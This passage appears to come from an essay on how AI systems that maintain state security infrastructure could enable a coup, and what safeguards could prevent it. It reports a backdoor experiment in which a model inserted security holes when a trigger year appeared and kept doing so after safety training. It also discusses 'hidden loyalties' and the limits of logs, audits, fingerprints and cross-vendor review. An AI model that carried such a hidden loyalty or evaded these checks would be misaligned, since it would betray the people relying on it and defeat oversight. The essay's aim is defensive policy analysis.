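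Forethought also warns that a model could have hidden loyalties. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, a model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Forethought considers such tricks basic and easy to discover in 2025, but expects them to become much harder to find. A ruler who dismissed engineers because he distrusted them would have to trust the people who trained the model, with fewer engineers to check it.

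### Firms and states

A firm can already run a security system without technical staff of its own. A shop that rents its cameras and software from a security company calls the company when something breaks. Human engineers still maintain the system, but they serve thousands of customers, so the shop pays for only a small share of their work. Doing without human engineers entirely would save a firm little, and a court could hold the firm liable for any errors that result.

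A state may want to go further than a business in doing without human engineers, because it values secrecy and independence and can pay for them. It can run duplicate systems, stockpile spare parts and survive errors that would ruin a business. It can also stop engineers from leaving the country, or borrow replacements from an ally, as Belarus did for its state television. Because it can keep its failures secret, outsiders might not learn whether an attempt had worked.

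Democratic states have less of this freedom. In Italy a parliamentary committee inspected the intelligence agencies, but it had to rely largely on what they showed it. Courts can also help, but Berger warns that judges often defer to the executive on security. When the Washington appeals court weighed an earlier request in the Anthropic case, it emphasized that it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

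### Proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It admits that laws are often unclear, that some dangerous steps are legal, and that strict rules would make the systems less useful. A single request may also look innocent even when the pattern over many sessions reveals a harmful purpose, so Forethought wants developers to keep logs and review them. Maintenance requests look especially innocent, so logs are more useful here than refusals. But somebody outside the ministry has to be able to read the logs, and Italy did not let Paragon, its spyware vendor, do so.

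Forethought considers contracts between governments and AI companies a particularly promising safeguard because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could not make the company drop its conditions, but it could exclude the company and buy from others. Such terms would bind a government only if all the suppliers it was willing to use insisted on them.

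Berger wants technology companies to publish clear rules on when they will cut off a security agency. He also warns that frequent cut-offs could lead agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. AI agents that could maintain an agency's own systems would make it easier to avoid those suppliers.

Another proposal is to buy military AI from several independent companies and divide control so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. In maintenance, one company's model could write each patch and another's could review it, which would make a hidden loyalty in either model less dangerous. This offers less protection against a ruler who chooses both models and writes their instructions, and the two models may still share blind spots.

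Forethought also wants independent auditors to search models for hidden loyalties. It wants developers to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone can check the model against it for later changes. This check is reliable and takes little computation, but it can't reveal a loyalty that was already there when the fingerprint was made. An audit might find one if the auditors can see the training data and detection methods keep up.

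Forethought concedes that a ruler could remove many of these protections, but thinks they would still deter people who might otherwise take an easy opportunity. Its proposals are also designed for democracies, and offer little against a government that already controls its courts and runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Other countries could still restrict that government's access to chips, and its remaining staff could still leak information.

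Forethought suggests that AI companies have several people review all code and give different stages of the work to different human teams, even after machines could do it all. Ministries could adopt the same rule. Reviewers who understood the system could then refuse orders or report what they saw. But reviewers with little to do may lose their skill or approve changes without checking them, and a ministry could fill the posts with loyalists. The rule would work best if the reviewers did not owe their jobs to the person whose orders they might have to refuse, for instance if a parliament or a court appointed some of them.
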